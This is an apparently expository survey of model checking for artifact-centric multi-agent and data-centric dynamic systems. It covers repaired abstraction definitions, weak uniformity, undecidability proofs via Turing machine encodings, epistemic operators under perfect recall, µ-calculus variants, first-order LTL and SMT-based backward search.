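### Repairing two definitions

The published semantics has an error in its clause for A φ U φ′. On every run, the clause requires φ′ to become true of *some* counterpart, but it should require this for every sequence of counterparts along the run. For example, the formula ∀x AX AF P(x) means that the number in P at the start will be in P again after one or more steps. Under the published clause, the formula is true in the abstraction, because a has the counterpart b and b has the counterpart a. It is false in the counter, because 0 never returns to P. The simulation theorem therefore fails for this operator.

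We can repair the clause by considering every sequence in which each individual is a counterpart of the one before it. On each such sequence, φ′ must eventually be true, and φ must be true at all earlier points. In the abstract counter, one such sequence stays at b forever after the first step, so ∀x AX AF P(x) is correctly false there.

The second problem is in the definition of the abstraction, which considers values separately and merges two of them if some renaming of a state exchanges them. Suppose a table of orders and their products contains the rows (k7, lamp) and (m3, vase), and none of these values is a constant. A renaming that swaps the two rows exchanges k7 with m3 and lamp with vase, so the abstraction has one individual for both orders and one for both products. The definition does not determine whether these two individuals form a row in the abstract table, because k7 and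 lamp form a row in the original but k7 and vase do not.

Merging less is enough. For each pattern of state, we keep one representative. Its table values and constants are separate individuals, and one more individual stands for all other values. An individual β is a counterpart of α if, in some transition of the original system, a value corresponds to α before the transition and to β after it. A b-bounded system has finitely many patterns, and each representative has at most b + |Con| + 1 individuals, so the abstraction is finite. It still simulates the original system, and for the counter it gives the same two individuals as before.

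### Systems without a bound

*Verification of Non-Uniform and Unbounded Artifact-Centric Systems* extends the method to systems without a bound, and to formulas with knowledge operators and function symbols. One example is the unbounded counter with an extra table, Q, that pairs the current number with every earlier one. All earlier numbers occur in Q in the same way, so one individual can represent all of them. After the initial state, three individuals are enough:

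| Individual | What it represents | Counterparts in the next state |
|---|---|---|
| a | the current number | c |
| b | all later numbers | a and b |
| c | all earlier numbers | c |

The abstraction has a second state for the start of the run, when there are no earlier numbers. The formula that no number ever returns to P is true here, because a number that leaves P becomes c and stays c.

The abstraction therefore verifies the formula for the unbounded system, although it could not for the plain counter. The table Q has no effect on which number is in P, so the formula is also true without Q. A designer can remove a spurious counterexample by adding a table that records the relevant history, even if this makes the system unbounded.

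This abstraction also satisfies the stronger formula that P is never empty and no number returns, which no finite database system satisfies. It can do so because in a counterpart model the individual a in one state and the individual a in the next do not represent the same number.

The abstraction of an AC-MAS can be infinite, although the paper states as a theorem, without proof, that it is always finite. The linked tape is a counterexample. Any two cells of the tape have different neighbours, so no permitted map can merge them. Tapes of different lengths therefore need different abstract states, and a machine that keeps using more tape needs infinitely many.

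Function symbols can cause the same problem in a bounded system. If the formula uses the function n + 1, the map between two states must preserve it. The identity is the only map from the natural numbers onto themselves that does so, so even the plain counter has infinitely many abstract states.

The abstraction can be finite without a bound if values differ in only finitely many ways. For example, if a schema consists of q one-column tables, counting each agent's copy separately, values other than the constants differ only in which tables contain them, which gives at most 2^q possibilities. But such tables can encode a two-counter machine, with the number of rows representing the value of each counter. Since the abstraction merges these rows, it represents counter values of 5 and 1 identically, and spurious counterexamples are unavoidable.

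### When the abstraction can be built

*Verification of Non-Uniform and Unbounded Artifact-Centric Systems* introduces *weak uniformity* as a condition for building the abstraction. In a weakly uniform system, if s and s′ have the same abstract state, and the same type of action leads from s to t and from s′ to t′, then t and t′ also have the same abstract state. Both the plain counter and the version with the table Q are weakly uniform.

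The proposed construction starts from the initial state and tries every action, using values from the current tables and a few from outside them. It keeps a successor only if its abstract state is new, then repeats from there. For the plain counter, it stops after the transition from 0 to 1.

Weak uniformity is not enough to make this construction correct. One counterexample is a counter that adds one at each step, but stays at n forever if a given Turing machine, which takes at least one step, halts after exactly n steps. This system is weakly uniform because each state contains one number and all states have the same abstract state. The construction again stops after the transition from 0 to 1 and returns the two-individual abstraction of the plain counter, in which no number is in P at two consecutive steps. This property is false in the actual system if the machine halts.

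A correct abstraction of this system makes the value *a* its own counterpart if and only if the machine halts. So no algorithm can build a correct abstraction for every bounded system, even though a finite one always exists. Uniformity determines which values persist because it compares joined instances, but weak uniformity does not, since it compares only the states before and after a transition.

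### What "decidability" means in the two titles

The 2013 paper has "decidability" in its title, and the 2014 paper is subtitled *Decidability through Abstraction*. In both, the decidable problem is whether a given finite abstraction satisfies a universal formula. If the abstraction satisfies the formula, so does the original system, but a failure in the abstraction does not settle whether the original satisfies it. Belardinelli and Lomuscio therefore call their method a "partial" procedure and "sound, albeit incomplete".

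Whether the original system satisfies the formula remains undecidable, even for bounded systems and universal formulas. For example, the 2-bounded step counter satisfies the universal formula AF State(halt) if and only if the machine halts.

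## Knowledge operators and the undecidability they cause by themselves

Most of the undecidability proofs so far use a temporal operator to express that a Turing machine reaches a halting state. A knowledge operator can express this without a temporal operator, because Kᵢ refers to every reachable state in which agent i's tables are the same as in the current state.

### An observer whose tables never change

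Take the linked-tape encoding of a Turing machine and add an observer o, which can only skip and whose only table is always empty. It cannot tell any two reachable states apart. Now consider the formula

K_o ¬State(halt)

The formula means that the observer knows the machine has not halted. It is true in s₀ if and only if no reachable state has "halt" in its State table, which holds exactly when the machine never halts. Belardinelli and colleagues do not give this reduction, but it follows directly from their definitions. Model checking is therefore undecidable even for formulas with one knowledge operator, no temporal operators and no variables.

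Even without temporal operators, evaluating Kᵢ can require following the transitions, because Kᵢ refers only to reachable states. For this observer, if φ is a sentence, K_o φ has the same truth value in every reachable state as AG φ has in s₀. At the other extreme, if an agent's own tables determine everyone else's, K φ is equivalent to φ and requires no search.

The observer adds no values to any state and doesn't affect uniformity, so the problem is undecidable for uniform systems. Adding the observer to the 2-bounded step counter shows that it is also undecidable for bounded systems. When K_o ¬State(halt) is false, a program can still refute it by running the machine until it halts.

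With a second agent, even a one-sided procedure is impossible. The system first writes an input of any length n into a table that agent d can see, then runs the machine on a copy of the input, leaving d's table unchanged. The formula K_o K̄_d State(halt) means that for every reachable state, there is a reachable state with the same input in which the machine has halted. It is true if and only if the machine halts on every input.

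Suppose the machine ignores its input and runs another machine T. Then it halts on every input exactly when T halts, so a procedure that could refute the formula could also confirm that T never halts. Suppose instead that, on input n, the machine runs T for n steps and loops forever if T has halted by then. Now it halts on every input exactly when T never halts, so a procedure that could confirm the formula could also confirm that T never halts.

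### Knowing that some value fits, and knowing which

Suppose the customer's catalogue contains the rows (lamp, 90) and (vase, 50), and the customer may swap the two budgets at any time. Nothing else ever changes, and the manufacturer has no Products table. With 90 as a constant, two formulas differ only in the order of quantifier and knowledge operator:

1. K_m ∃pc Products(pc, 90)
2. ∃pc K_m Products(pc, 90)

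The first formula means that the manufacturer knows that some product has a budget of 90. This is true because each of the two reachable states has a product with that budget. The second means that there is a particular product that the manufacturer knows has a budget of 90. This is false because the manufacturer cannot rule out the state in which the budgets are swapped. The truth values differ because the first formula allows a different product in each possible state, while the second requires a single product, chosen in the current state, to have the budget in all of them.

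The order of the quantifier and the knowledge operator matters for secrecy. The requirement that the supplier never learns a budget contains ¬∃b K_s Products(pc, b), so there must be no amount that the supplier knows to be the budget. The reverse order, ¬K_s ∃b Products(pc, b), would require the supplier not even to know that the product has a budget. No system can meet that requirement if every catalogue lists the product with some budget.

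Since quantifiers range over the active domain, a value from the current state may be absent from a state that the agent considers possible. Every atom that contains the value is false there, and its negation is true. This causes no difficulty for ∃b K_s Products(pc, b). An agent always considers the actual state possible, so any b that makes the formula true is in the current tables.

Negated atoms behave less intuitively. Suppose an agent sees only table P and cannot distinguish these two states:

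| State | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| s | 1 | 2 |
| t | 1 | empty |

In s, the formula ∃x K ¬P(x) is true, because 2 is not in P in either state. But K ∃x ¬P(x) is false, because the only value in t is 1, which is in P. Universal quantifiers do not commute with knowledge either. In t, ∀x K P(x) is true, but K ∀x P(x) is false, because s also contains 2, which is not in P. In s, the formula K ∀x ∃v v = x is true, as it always is, but ∀x K ∃v v = x is false, because 2 does not occur in t. Belardinelli and Lomuscio's 2012 logic of knowledge and linear time avoids these discrepancies by letting quantifiers range over one fixed set of individuals at every moment.

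Uniformity limits what an agent can know about a particular value. Suppose the interpretation domain is infinite and all initial values are constants. Let u be a value in the current state that is neither a constant nor in agent i's tables. Take a run that leads to this state and swap u with an unused value w throughout. By uniformity, the result is also a run of the system, so the renamed state is reachable. Agent i's tables are the same in both states, but u does not appear in the renamed state, so every atom containing u is false there. Agent i therefore knows no atomic fact about u.

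In a uniform version of the order-to-cash scenario, a budget that enters the system during a run is secret from the supplier as long as it does not appear in the supplier's tables. The argument does not apply to the initial budgets, because they are constants, or to systems that are not uniform. For example, if a hidden table always contains the successor of the number in a visible table, an agent that sees 5 knows that the hidden number is 6.

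### Knowledge in the finite abstraction

Belardinelli and colleagues rename whole runs in the same way to prove that, when all initial values are constants, any system that meets uniformity's condition on transitions also meets its condition on knowledge.

A finite abstraction needs spare values for knowledge just as it does for transitions. Take the system that starts with the constant 1 in P and replaces the value with any different one at each step, and add the observer. The formula

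EX ∃x ( P(x) ∧ K̄_o ( ¬P(1) ∧ ¬P(x) ) )

means that the system can move to some value x while the observer considers possible a state that contains neither 1 nor x. It is true over the natural numbers but false over {1, 2}, where no third value exists.

For common knowledge, the abstraction has to match chains of indistinguishable states, which can have any length. Suppose agent a holds table A and agent b holds table B. Each table contains one value, initially the constant 1, and the system can replace either value with any other. The table shows a chain in the infinite system and a match over {1, 2, 3, 4}:

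| Agent that cannot tell this state from the previous one | A and B, infinite system | A and B, finite system |
|---|---|---|
| (first state) | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| a | 1, 7 | 1, 2 |
| b | 9, 7 | 3, 2 |
| a | 9, 4 | 3, 4 |
| b | 6, 4 | 2, 4 |

The name 2 first stands for 7, then for 6 once 7 has left the tables and no variable holds it. Each link in the chain compares only two neighbouring states, so common knowledge requires no more values than a single agent's knowledge.

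On the finite system, a model checker can group the reachable states by the contents of agent i's tables. Kᵢ φ is true in a state if φ is true throughout that state's group. For C φ, the model checker merges groups of different agents that share a state until no more can be merged, then applies the same test to the merged groups.

### Agents that remember

In all these systems, an agent's knowledge depends only on its current tables. Engelhardt, Gammie and van der Meyden call this the observational view in *Model Checking Knowledge and Linear Time* and compare it with two others. In the clock view, an agent also knows how many steps have passed. Under synchronous perfect recall, it remembers what it observed at every step.

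Van der Meyden's lecture slides *Dynamics of Common Knowledge* illustrate the difference with a sender that can send a single message, which arrives either at once or one second later. The sender sees only whether it has sent the message, and the receiver sees only whether the message has arrived. Suppose the message arrives at once.

Under the observational view, the sender never knows that the message has arrived, because its local state would be the same if the message were still on its way. With perfect recall, the sender knows this one second after sending, since the delay cannot be longer. The receiver then knows that the sender knows, and every further second adds another such layer. But the arrival never becomes common knowledge. The sender cannot rule out that the message took a second to arrive, and in that case the receiver could not rule out that it was sent a second later and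 arrived at once. Alternating these two possibilities gives a chain of histories in which the message arrives later and later, ending with one in which it has not yet arrived.

Engelhardt and colleagues show that perfect recall in a finite system amounts to observational knowledge in an infinite system whose states each record a run and a time in that run. To have perfect recall, an agent in an AC-MAS would need a log of its past tables. This log would grow with every step, so the system would no longer be bounded.

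A fixed amount of memory causes no such problem. If an agent remembers only its last m local states, the designer can give it m extra copies of its tables to store them. First-order postconditions can shift the contents from each copy to the next at every step, so the system stays uniform. If each state had at most b values before, it now has at most (m + 1)b.

### Perfect recall and common knowledge over finite systems

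With perfect recall, model checking can be undecidable even for systems that have finitely many states and no data. Van der Meyden and Shilov proved this in 1999 for linear time, where formulas describe single runs. Shilov and Garanina (2002), in *Combining Knowledge and Fixpoints*, extended the results to branching time. For two or more agents with synchronous perfect recall, the results are:

| Operators | Linear time | Branching time |
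|---|---|---|
| next, until and knowledge | decidable, nonelementary | decidable, nonelementary |
| next and common knowledge, without until | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| until and common knowledge | undecidable | undecidable |
| µ-calculus with knowledge | (not applicable) | undecidable |

*Nonelementary* means that no tower of exponentials of fixed height bounds the running time for all formulas. The epistemic µ-calculus can define common knowledge using fixed points, so it needs no separate operator for it. *Model checking an Epistemic μ-calculus with Synchronous and Perfect Recall Semantics* (Bozianu, Dima and Enea, 2013) identifies a decidable fragment of this logic by restricting free variables under knowledge operators so that formulas cannot express any form of common knowledge.

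The following construction shows why until and common knowledge are so powerful together. A finite system writes two rows of symbols, one column per step, followed by an end marker. Each row describes a configuration of a Turing machine. A hidden choice at the start determines whether the two rows will be equal or the lower row will be the configuration that follows the upper one. Finite memory is enough to enforce either choice, because a cell's next content depends only on the cell and its two neighbours. Agent 1 sees the upper row, agent 2 sees the lower row, and both have perfect recall.

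Suppose the machine passes through the configurations c₀, c₁, c₂ and so on. At the end marker, these histories form a chain:

| Upper row | Lower row | Agent that cannot tell this history from the next |
|---|---|---|
| c₀ | c₁ | 2 |
| c₁ | c₁ | 1 |
| c₁ | c₂ | 2 |
| c₂ | c₂ | 1 |

The chain follows the computation for as long as it fits into the row. The chain can also run backwards, but this doesn't let it reach a halting configuration that the computation itself wouldn't reach. Because the machine is deterministic, configurations connected by forward or backward steps eventually lead to the same configuration, and a halting configuration leads only to itself.

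The machine therefore halts if and only if some run with c₀ in its upper row reaches an end marker where it is not common knowledge that the upper row contains no halting state. "Some run reaches" is a form of until, which allows rows of any length. Without until, the number of next operators in the formula limits the length of the row, and without common knowledge, the nesting of single-agent knowledge operators limits how many steps of the computation the formula can follow.

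Because FO-CTLK contains both until and common knowledge, model checking it would be undecidable if its agents had perfect recall, even over a finite interpretation domain. According to *On the Complexity of Model Checking Knowledge and Time* (Bozzelli, Maubert and Murano, 2024), model checking CTL with common knowledge under the observational view remains in polynomial time when the input lists every state.

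Without common knowledge, a model checker can handle one agent with perfect recall by tracking the set of states the agent considers possible. At each step it replaces these states with their successors and keeps those that fit the new observation. For a formula such as K_a K_b p, it also has to track what b considers possible in each case that a considers possible, which requires sets of sets. Every further switch between agents adds an exponential. Bozzelli and colleagues proved that the problem is (k − 1)-EXPSPACE-complete for formulas in which the nested operators form at most k blocks, each belonging to one agent. This means PSPACE for k = 1 and EXPSPACE for k = 2.

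Past-time operators make model checking harder. *Agent-Alternation-Free Epistemic Metric Temporal Logic with Past* (Bollig, 2026) shows that with these operators the problem is EXPSPACE-complete even if all nested knowledge operators belong to the same agent. Two histories can end in the same state and still differ in what was true earlier, so the model checker has to track more than the possible current states. Adding probabilities can make the problem undecidable even without common knowledge. *Undecidable Cases of Model Checking Probabilistic Temporal-Epistemic Logic* (van der Meyden and Patra, 2015) proves this for synchronous perfect recall when temporal operators can refer to points arbitrarily far in the future.

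Some restrictions on the system make model checking with common knowledge decidable again. Engelhardt and colleagues gave a PSPACE procedure for linear-time specifications when agents communicate only by broadcasting to everyone at once, as players do when they bid and play cards in bridge. Bozzelli and colleagues obtained the same bound for systems with *no learning*, in which agents gain no new knowledge during a run, provided that agents know how many steps have passed. If agents with perfect recall notice only changes in what they observe, it is still open whether model checking with common knowledge is decidable under no learning.

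## Quantifying over persistent values, and the case of linear time

A variable in an FO-CTLK formula can still refer to a value that has left every table. In *Verification of Relational Data-Centric Dynamic Systems with External Services*, Bagheri Hariri, Calvanese and colleagues developed a parallel approach and studied logics with and without this ability. They concluded that model checking over bounded systems is decidable only for logics without it. This turned out to be wrong for branching time, but their argument holds for linear time, where a formula describes one run at a time.

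### Databases that call outside services

A *data-centric dynamic system* consists of a database, a set of actions, and rules that determine when each action is possible. It has no agents. An action builds the next state from queries on the current one, and any value that it does not explicitly copy disappears. New values come from *service calls*, whose results the system does not control.

Calvanese and Montali (2017), in *Integrated Modeling and Verification of Processes and Data*, give an example with hotel prices. A service that asks the user for a currency is called nondeterministic, because the user may answer differently each time. A service that converts a price at the exchange rate of a given date is called deterministic, because if it converts 95 euros to 115 dollars for 25 April, it must give the same answer whenever the system repeats the call.

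A system with deterministic services has to store every answer so that it can repeat it, and this stored history can grow even when the tables do not. Suppose a system has two one-column tables, R and Q, and R initially contains a. Its only action replaces a value x in R with f(x) in Q, and moves a value in Q back to R, so each state contains one value. If f is deterministic, a run can go through a, f(a), f(f(a)) and so on, all different, and the system has to store all of them. It does not have to store any of them if f is nondeterministic.

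Bagheri Hariri and colleagues therefore use two kinds of bound. A *state-bounded* system is bounded in the same sense as an AC-MAS. A system is *run-bounded* if there is a limit on how many different values can occur in its tables over a whole run. The system with R and Q is state-bounded but not run-bounded. The order-to-cash program is not run-bounded either, even when limited to 40 values per state, because customers can keep creating orders with new ids forever.

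### Three ranges for a quantifier

The specification languages are first-order versions of the µ-calculus. In this logic, ⟨−⟩φ means that φ is true in some next state, and [−]φ means that φ is true in every next state. The operator µ defines the smallest set of states that satisfies an equation. For example, EF φ becomes

µZ. ( φ ∨ ⟨−⟩Z )

On a finite system, the marking procedure computes this set. The operator ν defines the largest such set, so AG φ becomes νZ. ( φ ∧ [−]Z ).

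The three versions differ in which values a variable can hold:

| Logic | Values that a quantifier ranges over | After the value leaves the tables |
|---|---|---|
| µL | the whole interpretation domain | the variable keeps it |
| µLA | the active domain of the current state | the variable keeps it |
| µLP | the active domain of the current state | the formula no longer follows it |

The temporal part of FO-CTLK is a fragment of µLA. In µLP, a formula that carries x into a next state must also test whether x is still in the tables, written live(x). Let Shipped(x) stand for the formula that order x has shipped. The µLP counterpart of EF Shipped(x) is

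µZ. ( Shipped(x) ∨ ⟨−⟩( live(x) ∧ Z ) )

The formula with live(x) ∧ Z means that the order can ship and that its id stays in the tables until then. With live(x) → Z instead, the formula is also true if the id can disappear before the order ships.

Calvanese and Montali motivate µLP by pointing out that identifiers can be reused. For example, a university dismisses student 123 and later gives the number 123 to a new student. A µLA formula that tracks 123 would treat the two students as one, whereas a µLP formula stops tracking the number when it leaves the tables. However, live(x) tests only whether the value occurs somewhere in the tables. In the order-to-cash scenario, a material order has the same id as its purchase order, so k7 can stay in the tables after the customer has deleted purchase order k7. A new purchase order with that id could then be mistaken for the old one.

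### Run-bounded and state-bounded systems

Bagheri Hariri and colleagues prove that model checking µLA is decidable for run-bounded systems with deterministic services. Such a system can have infinitely many states, because a service may return any of infinitely many values. They convert the system into one that has nondeterministic services and stores every past answer in its tables. Each run has a bounded number of values, so the new system is state-bounded. Values never leave its tables, so a formula that refers back to an earlier value is true or false regardless of whether it also requires that value to persist.

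They prove that µLP is decidable for state-bounded systems with nondeterministic services. Their algorithm constructs a finite system one state at a time. The possible answers to the service calls fall into finitely many cases, depending on which answers equal each other, a current value or a constant. The algorithm keeps at least one successor for each case. If a case requires a value that is neither current nor a constant, the algorithm reuses, if possible, an earlier value that is no longer in the tables.

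The earlier example system starts with the constant 1 in P and replaces the value with any different one at each step. From {1}, the construction adds a transition to {2}, with 2 as the new value. From {2}, it adds a transition back to {1} and another to {3}, where 3 stands for a value other than 1 and 2. From {3}, it adds a transition back to {1} and another to {2}, reusing 2 instead of introducing a new value. The resulting system has three states and five transitions, and checking it gives the right answer for every µLP formula without new constants.

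Some µLA formulas have different truth values in the original system and this finite one. An earlier formula required the system to move to some value x and then pass through two states that contain neither 1 nor x. That formula is true in the original system but false in the finite one. If x also has to persist, the formula is false in both.

The algorithm stops on every state-bounded system, even if the bound is unknown. Whether a run bound exists is undecidable, just as it is for state bounds, so Bagheri Hariri and colleagues give conditions that a program can check in polynomial time and that guarantee a bound. Both use a graph of how actions move values, with special arrows for values that pass through a service call:

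- **Weak acyclicity** guarantees a run bound for deterministic services. The nodes of its graph are table columns, and no cycle may contain a special arrow. Such a cycle could feed the answers of a service back into the same service forever.
- **GR-acyclicity** guarantees a state bound for nondeterministic services. The nodes of its graph are tables. The condition forbids a cycle that can keep generating new values and pass them into another cycle that keeps them.

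The system with R and Q is not weakly acyclic, because its only cycle includes the call to f. It is GR-acyclic, because the values move around a single cycle and do not accumulate. If the action instead keeps every value in R and Q and adds f(x) to Q for each x in R, then Q can grow at each step. The graph then has a cycle at R, a special arrow from R to Q, and a cycle at Q, so the system is not GR-acyclic. Both tests ignore most of the conditions in the queries, so a system that fails them may still be bounded.

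### Why FO-CTLK can remember values

The 2012 paper also states as a theorem that model checking µLA is undecidable for state-bounded systems. Calvanese and colleagues showed in 2018 that this is false. The 2012 proof used a formula of first-order linear temporal logic and assumed that µLA could express it. The µ-calculus can express every formula of propositional linear temporal logic, and researchers had generally assumed that this extends to first-order formulas.

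For bounded, uniform systems, the finite abstraction for FO-CTLK already allows for remembered values. Calvanese and colleagues extended it to µLA in 2016 and to µL in 2018. A remembered value that is neither a constant nor in the current tables can affect which transitions are possible only through the choice of a new value, so the abstraction only has to keep it distinct from the others.

The same reasoning shows that the three logics have equally strong notions of bisimulation over uniform systems. A bisimulation for µLP matches states by renamings that need to agree only on values that persist. The earlier counter and two-value cycle, neither of which is uniform, are bisimilar in this sense.

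Suppose that two uniform systems have infinite domains of the same size and are bisimilar in the sense of µLP. Calvanese and colleagues choose a one-to-one correspondence between the two domains and keep it for the whole run. A matching transition might introduce a value that this correspondence pairs with something else, such as a deleted order. Uniformity then guarantees another transition with the right value in its place. The systems therefore satisfy the same µL formulas, including formulas that refer to values after they have been deleted.

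Calvanese and colleagues conclude that µL, µLA and µLP have the same expressive power over systems with finite active domains. That is, if a µL formula is true in one of two such systems and false in the other, some µLP formula also distinguishes them. The result does not give a method for translating each µL formula into µLP.

Persistence still has an advantage, because a single finite system works for all µLP formulas, whereas for µLA and µL the finite system has to grow with the number of variables in the formula.

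The 2012 paper left open whether µL is decidable for run-bounded systems with deterministic services. It showed that no finite system can satisfy exactly the same µL formulas, because for any n, a formula can require n different values in n different successors of the initial state. The 2018 result for µL settles the question, because a run-bounded system with deterministic services can be rewritten as a state-bounded one with nondeterministic services. The rewritten system is uniform, so µL is decidable for it using a finite system that may depend on the formula.

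### When every run has to repeat a value

A formula of linear temporal logic (LTL) is evaluated on a single run and contains no operators such as A and E that quantify over runs. X φ means that φ is true at the next point of the run, F φ that it is true now or at some later point, and G φ that it is true from now on. A system satisfies a formula if every run does. First-order LTL adds quantifiers over the active domain, and a variable can keep its value from one point of the run to later ones.

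In the replacement system, consider the formula

F ∃x ( P(x) ∧ X F P(x) )

The formula means that on every run, some value occurs in P at two different points. It is false over the natural numbers, because the run 1, 2, 3, 4, … never repeats a value, but true over any finite domain, because every infinite run must then repeat one. So no restriction of this system to a finite domain gives the right answer, even though the formula has only one variable.

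The branching-time formula AF ∃x ( P(x) ∧ EX EF P(x) ) requires only that the value return on some continuation. It is true over both the natural numbers and the larger finite domains. With AX AF in place of EX EF, the formula requires the value to return on every continuation, and it is false over the natural numbers and over finite domains with at least three values. No µL formula can replace the LTL formula, because every µL formula has the same truth value in the infinite system as in its restriction to a sufficiently large finite domain, and the LTL formula does not.

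The abstraction proof for FO-CTLK fails for LTL because the matching run must be chosen before x is bound. After a branching-time formula binds x, the next A or E quantifies anew over the runs from the current state, so a matching run can be chosen to suit the value of x. In LTL, a single run must match for the values bound at every point along it, and there can be infinitely many of these values.

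### A Turing machine written along a run

A formula that compares values along one run can also check the computation of a Turing machine, even in a system with almost no structure. The initial state is empty, and each later state contains one symbol from a finite alphabet and one value from an infinite domain. Any of these later states can follow any other. If each symbol is a table without columns, the system is 1-bounded and uniform.

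A run can then describe a computation as a series of blocks. Each block starts with the symbol # and lists the tape cells of one configuration, with one state for each cell. The value in the state names the cell, and the symbol gives its contents and, if the head is there, the machine state. The earlier example machine, which halts after three steps, needs two cells:

| Step | Start of block | Cell c0 | Cell w5 |
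|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | # | blank, head in A | blank |
| 1 | # | 1 | blank, head in B |
| 2 | # | 1, head in A | 1 |
| 3 | # | 1 | 1, head in halt |

The rows, in order, are twelve states of a single run, after which the last row repeats forever. The values in the # states do not matter.

Most runs of this system are nonsense, so the formula has to pick out the correct ones. It requires the first block to contain the input followed by any number of blank cells, and forbids a block to name the same cell twice. It also requires each block to list the same cells in the same order as the previous one. The main part of this last condition is

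G ∀x ( ¬# ∧ Val(x) → X ∀y ( ¬# ∧ Val(y) → Next(x, y) ) )

Here Val contains the value of the current state, and Next(x, y) abbreviates the formula that cell x comes immediately before cell y in the next block:

¬# U ( # ∧ X ( ¬# U ( ¬# ∧ Val(x) ∧ X ( ¬# ∧ Val(y) ) ) ) )

Similar conditions cover the first and last cells of each block. Once the formula can identify cell x in the next block, it can check that the cell's new symbol follows from the old symbols of x and its neighbours. The head must stay within the listed cells.

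Let ψ combine these conditions with the requirement that the machine eventually halts. If the machine halts, it visits only finitely many cells, so some run with long enough blocks satisfies ψ. If it never halts, no run satisfies ψ. The system therefore satisfies ¬ψ if and only if the machine never halts, so model checking first-order LTL is undecidable even for 1-bounded, uniform systems.

Blocks can have any length, so two states that describe the same cell can be any distance apart. The operator G repeats the comparison at every point with new values of x and y, so two variables are enough for a tape of any length. In the earlier encoding for bounded but not necessarily uniform systems, the transitions carried out the computation and the formula only tested for "halt". Here the transitions are unrestricted, and the formula checks the computation.

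A branching-time formula cannot require all these comparisons to succeed on the same continuation. If it requires only that each cell have some continuation in which its successor is correct, that continuation can differ from cell to cell. Requiring the comparisons to succeed on every continuation fails because this system also allows incorrect ones.

Calvanese and colleagues prove the same result using a similar system and a theorem they credit to earlier work on LTL with a *freeze quantifier*. Formulas of that logic describe infinite sequences of symbols and values. They can store the current value in a register and test whether a later value equals the stored one. The translation turns "store the value" into ∃x ( Val(x) ∧ … ) and the test into Val(x). One register is enough for undecidability, so the first-order formulas need only one variable, which they can reuse. Undecidability holds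 even for a single fixed system. CTL\*, which allows whole LTL formulas after A and E, is therefore undecidable over bounded, uniform systems if its quantifiers can bind variables across temporal operators.

### Choosing the values before the run

Model checking LTL becomes decidable again over bounded, uniform systems if the only quantifiers that carry values across time are universal ones at the front of the formula. For example, the formula

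∀x G ( Paid(x) → F Shipped(x) )

means that on every run, every paid order ships. Here x ranges over the whole interpretation domain, since most orders do not exist when the run begins. To find a violation, a model checker can choose a value for x first and then look for a run that violates the rest of the formula. Only one value has to keep its identity along that run, and the abstraction for FO-CTLK already provides matching runs for a fixed choice of values.

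It matters whether the quantifiers are universal or existential. In ψ, the universal quantifiers over x and y can also move to the front. But the system has to satisfy ¬ψ, in which they become existential. The values that witness an error can then differ from run to run, so the model checker can no longer choose them before the run.

*Automatic Verification of Data-Centric Business Processes* (Deutsch, Hull and colleagues, 2009) also allows quantifiers to have temporal operators in their scope only at the outermost level of a formula. It identifies a class of artifact systems for which verifying first-order LTL is decidable even if states can grow without limit. This verification problem is PSPACE-complete, as is LTL model checking for finite systems.

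This class of systems limits how rules and formulas can query the data instead of imposing a bound. Each system has a read-only database and tables that change during the run. Rules and formulas can query the database more freely, but according to Bagheri Hariri and colleagues, they can query the changing tables only by testing whether a table contains a given row of constants. For instance, a rule could test whether a table contains the row ("express", "enabled"), but not whether any order is still open.

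This limit cannot be relaxed much. Verification becomes undecidable if rules can test whether a changing table is empty, which is the test the two-counter encodings rely on. It also becomes undecidable if we add a single functional dependency, a constraint such as "no two rows have the same id and different products", or if we move from linear time to CTL\*.

In a 2011 follow-up, Damaggio, Deutsch and Vianu restricted the model differently. They removed the changing tables and kept only the read-only database and a fixed set of variables that the system can update. This let them allow certain database constraints, including functional dependencies, and some arithmetic in conditions.

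### Searching backwards from a bad state

For *safety properties*, which require that no run reaches a bad state, a model checker can work with formulas that describe sets of states instead of listing the states. Calvanese, Ghilardi and colleagues (2018), in *Verification of Data-Aware Processes via Array-Based Systems (Extended Version)*, use this approach to check artifact systems for every possible initial database at once. The search works backwards:

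1. Start with a formula that describes the bad states.
2. Compute a formula for the states that can reach them in one transition.
3. Test whether an initial state satisfies the new formula. If so, the system is unsafe.
4. Test whether the earlier formulas already cover all the states it describes. If so, the system is safe. Otherwise, repeat from step 2 with the new formula.

This is the same marking procedure, except that each round can mark infinitely many states. The tests in steps 3 and 4 use a *satisfiability modulo theories* (SMT) solver, a program that determines whether formulas are satisfiable given facts about, for example, arrays. Arrays of unlimited length represent the tables that the system can change.

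*Formal Modeling and SMT-Based Parameterized Verification of Data-Aware BPMN (Extended Version)* (2019) describes a difficulty with step 2. Suppose an action chooses a product from a read-only catalogue and records its supplier, and a state is bad if the recorded supplier is Acme. The formula for the previous states then contains the condition "there is a product x whose supplier is Acme". The variable x refers to the catalogue, not to anything the system has recorded. Such variables can accumulate from round to round, and the formulas no longer have the form the standard procedure requires.

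Calvanese, Ghilardi and colleagues remove them with a tool from model theory called *model completion*. In the example, adding an Acme product to a catalogue that has none does not change any existing row. Since the question covers all possible databases, the search can assume that the product exists and replace the condition with "true". A model completion generalises this idea by describing databases that already contain every element an extension could supply. In these databases, every formula has an equivalent without quantifiers.

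*Formal Modeling and SMT-Based Parameterized Verification of Multi-Case Data-Aware BPMN* (2019) distinguishes two kinds of system. One of them, the *simple artifact system*, has a read-only database and a fixed number of records that it can update. If the references between the database's tables contain no cycles, only finitely many conditions can describe these records, so the search always ends. The records can still take infinitely many values during a run.

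A *relational artifact system* can also update tables with any number of rows. If such a system can reach a bad state, the search finds this after finitely many rounds, because the path to that state is finite. If the system is safe, the search may continue forever unless further restrictions apply. Calvanese, Ghilardi and colleagues identified a new class of systems for which safety is decidable and implemented their methods in MCMT, an existing model checker for array-based systems.

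## Ordered data and agents that join or leave

Uniform systems can compare arbitrary values only for equality, so they cannot enforce a rule such as "a new bid must be higher than the last one". An AC-MAS also has a fixed list of agents. Several papers extend finite abstraction to remove one or both of these limits.

### Auctions with rational prices

Belardinelli, in *Model Checking Auctions as Artifact Systems* (2014), models English auctions, in which bidders raise their bids and the highest bidder gets the item. Several items can be on sale at once. The agents are an auctioneer and a fixed number of bidders:

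| Table | Contents | Agents that hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Base | item, base price | all |
| Status | item, "active" or "term" (bidding has ended) | all |
| Bidᵢ | item, current bid of bidder i | all |
| TValueᵢ | item, true value (the most that bidder i will pay) | bidder i |

Prices are rational numbers. Bidder i may bid on an active item if the bid is higher than every other bidder's and no higher than bidder i's true value for the item.

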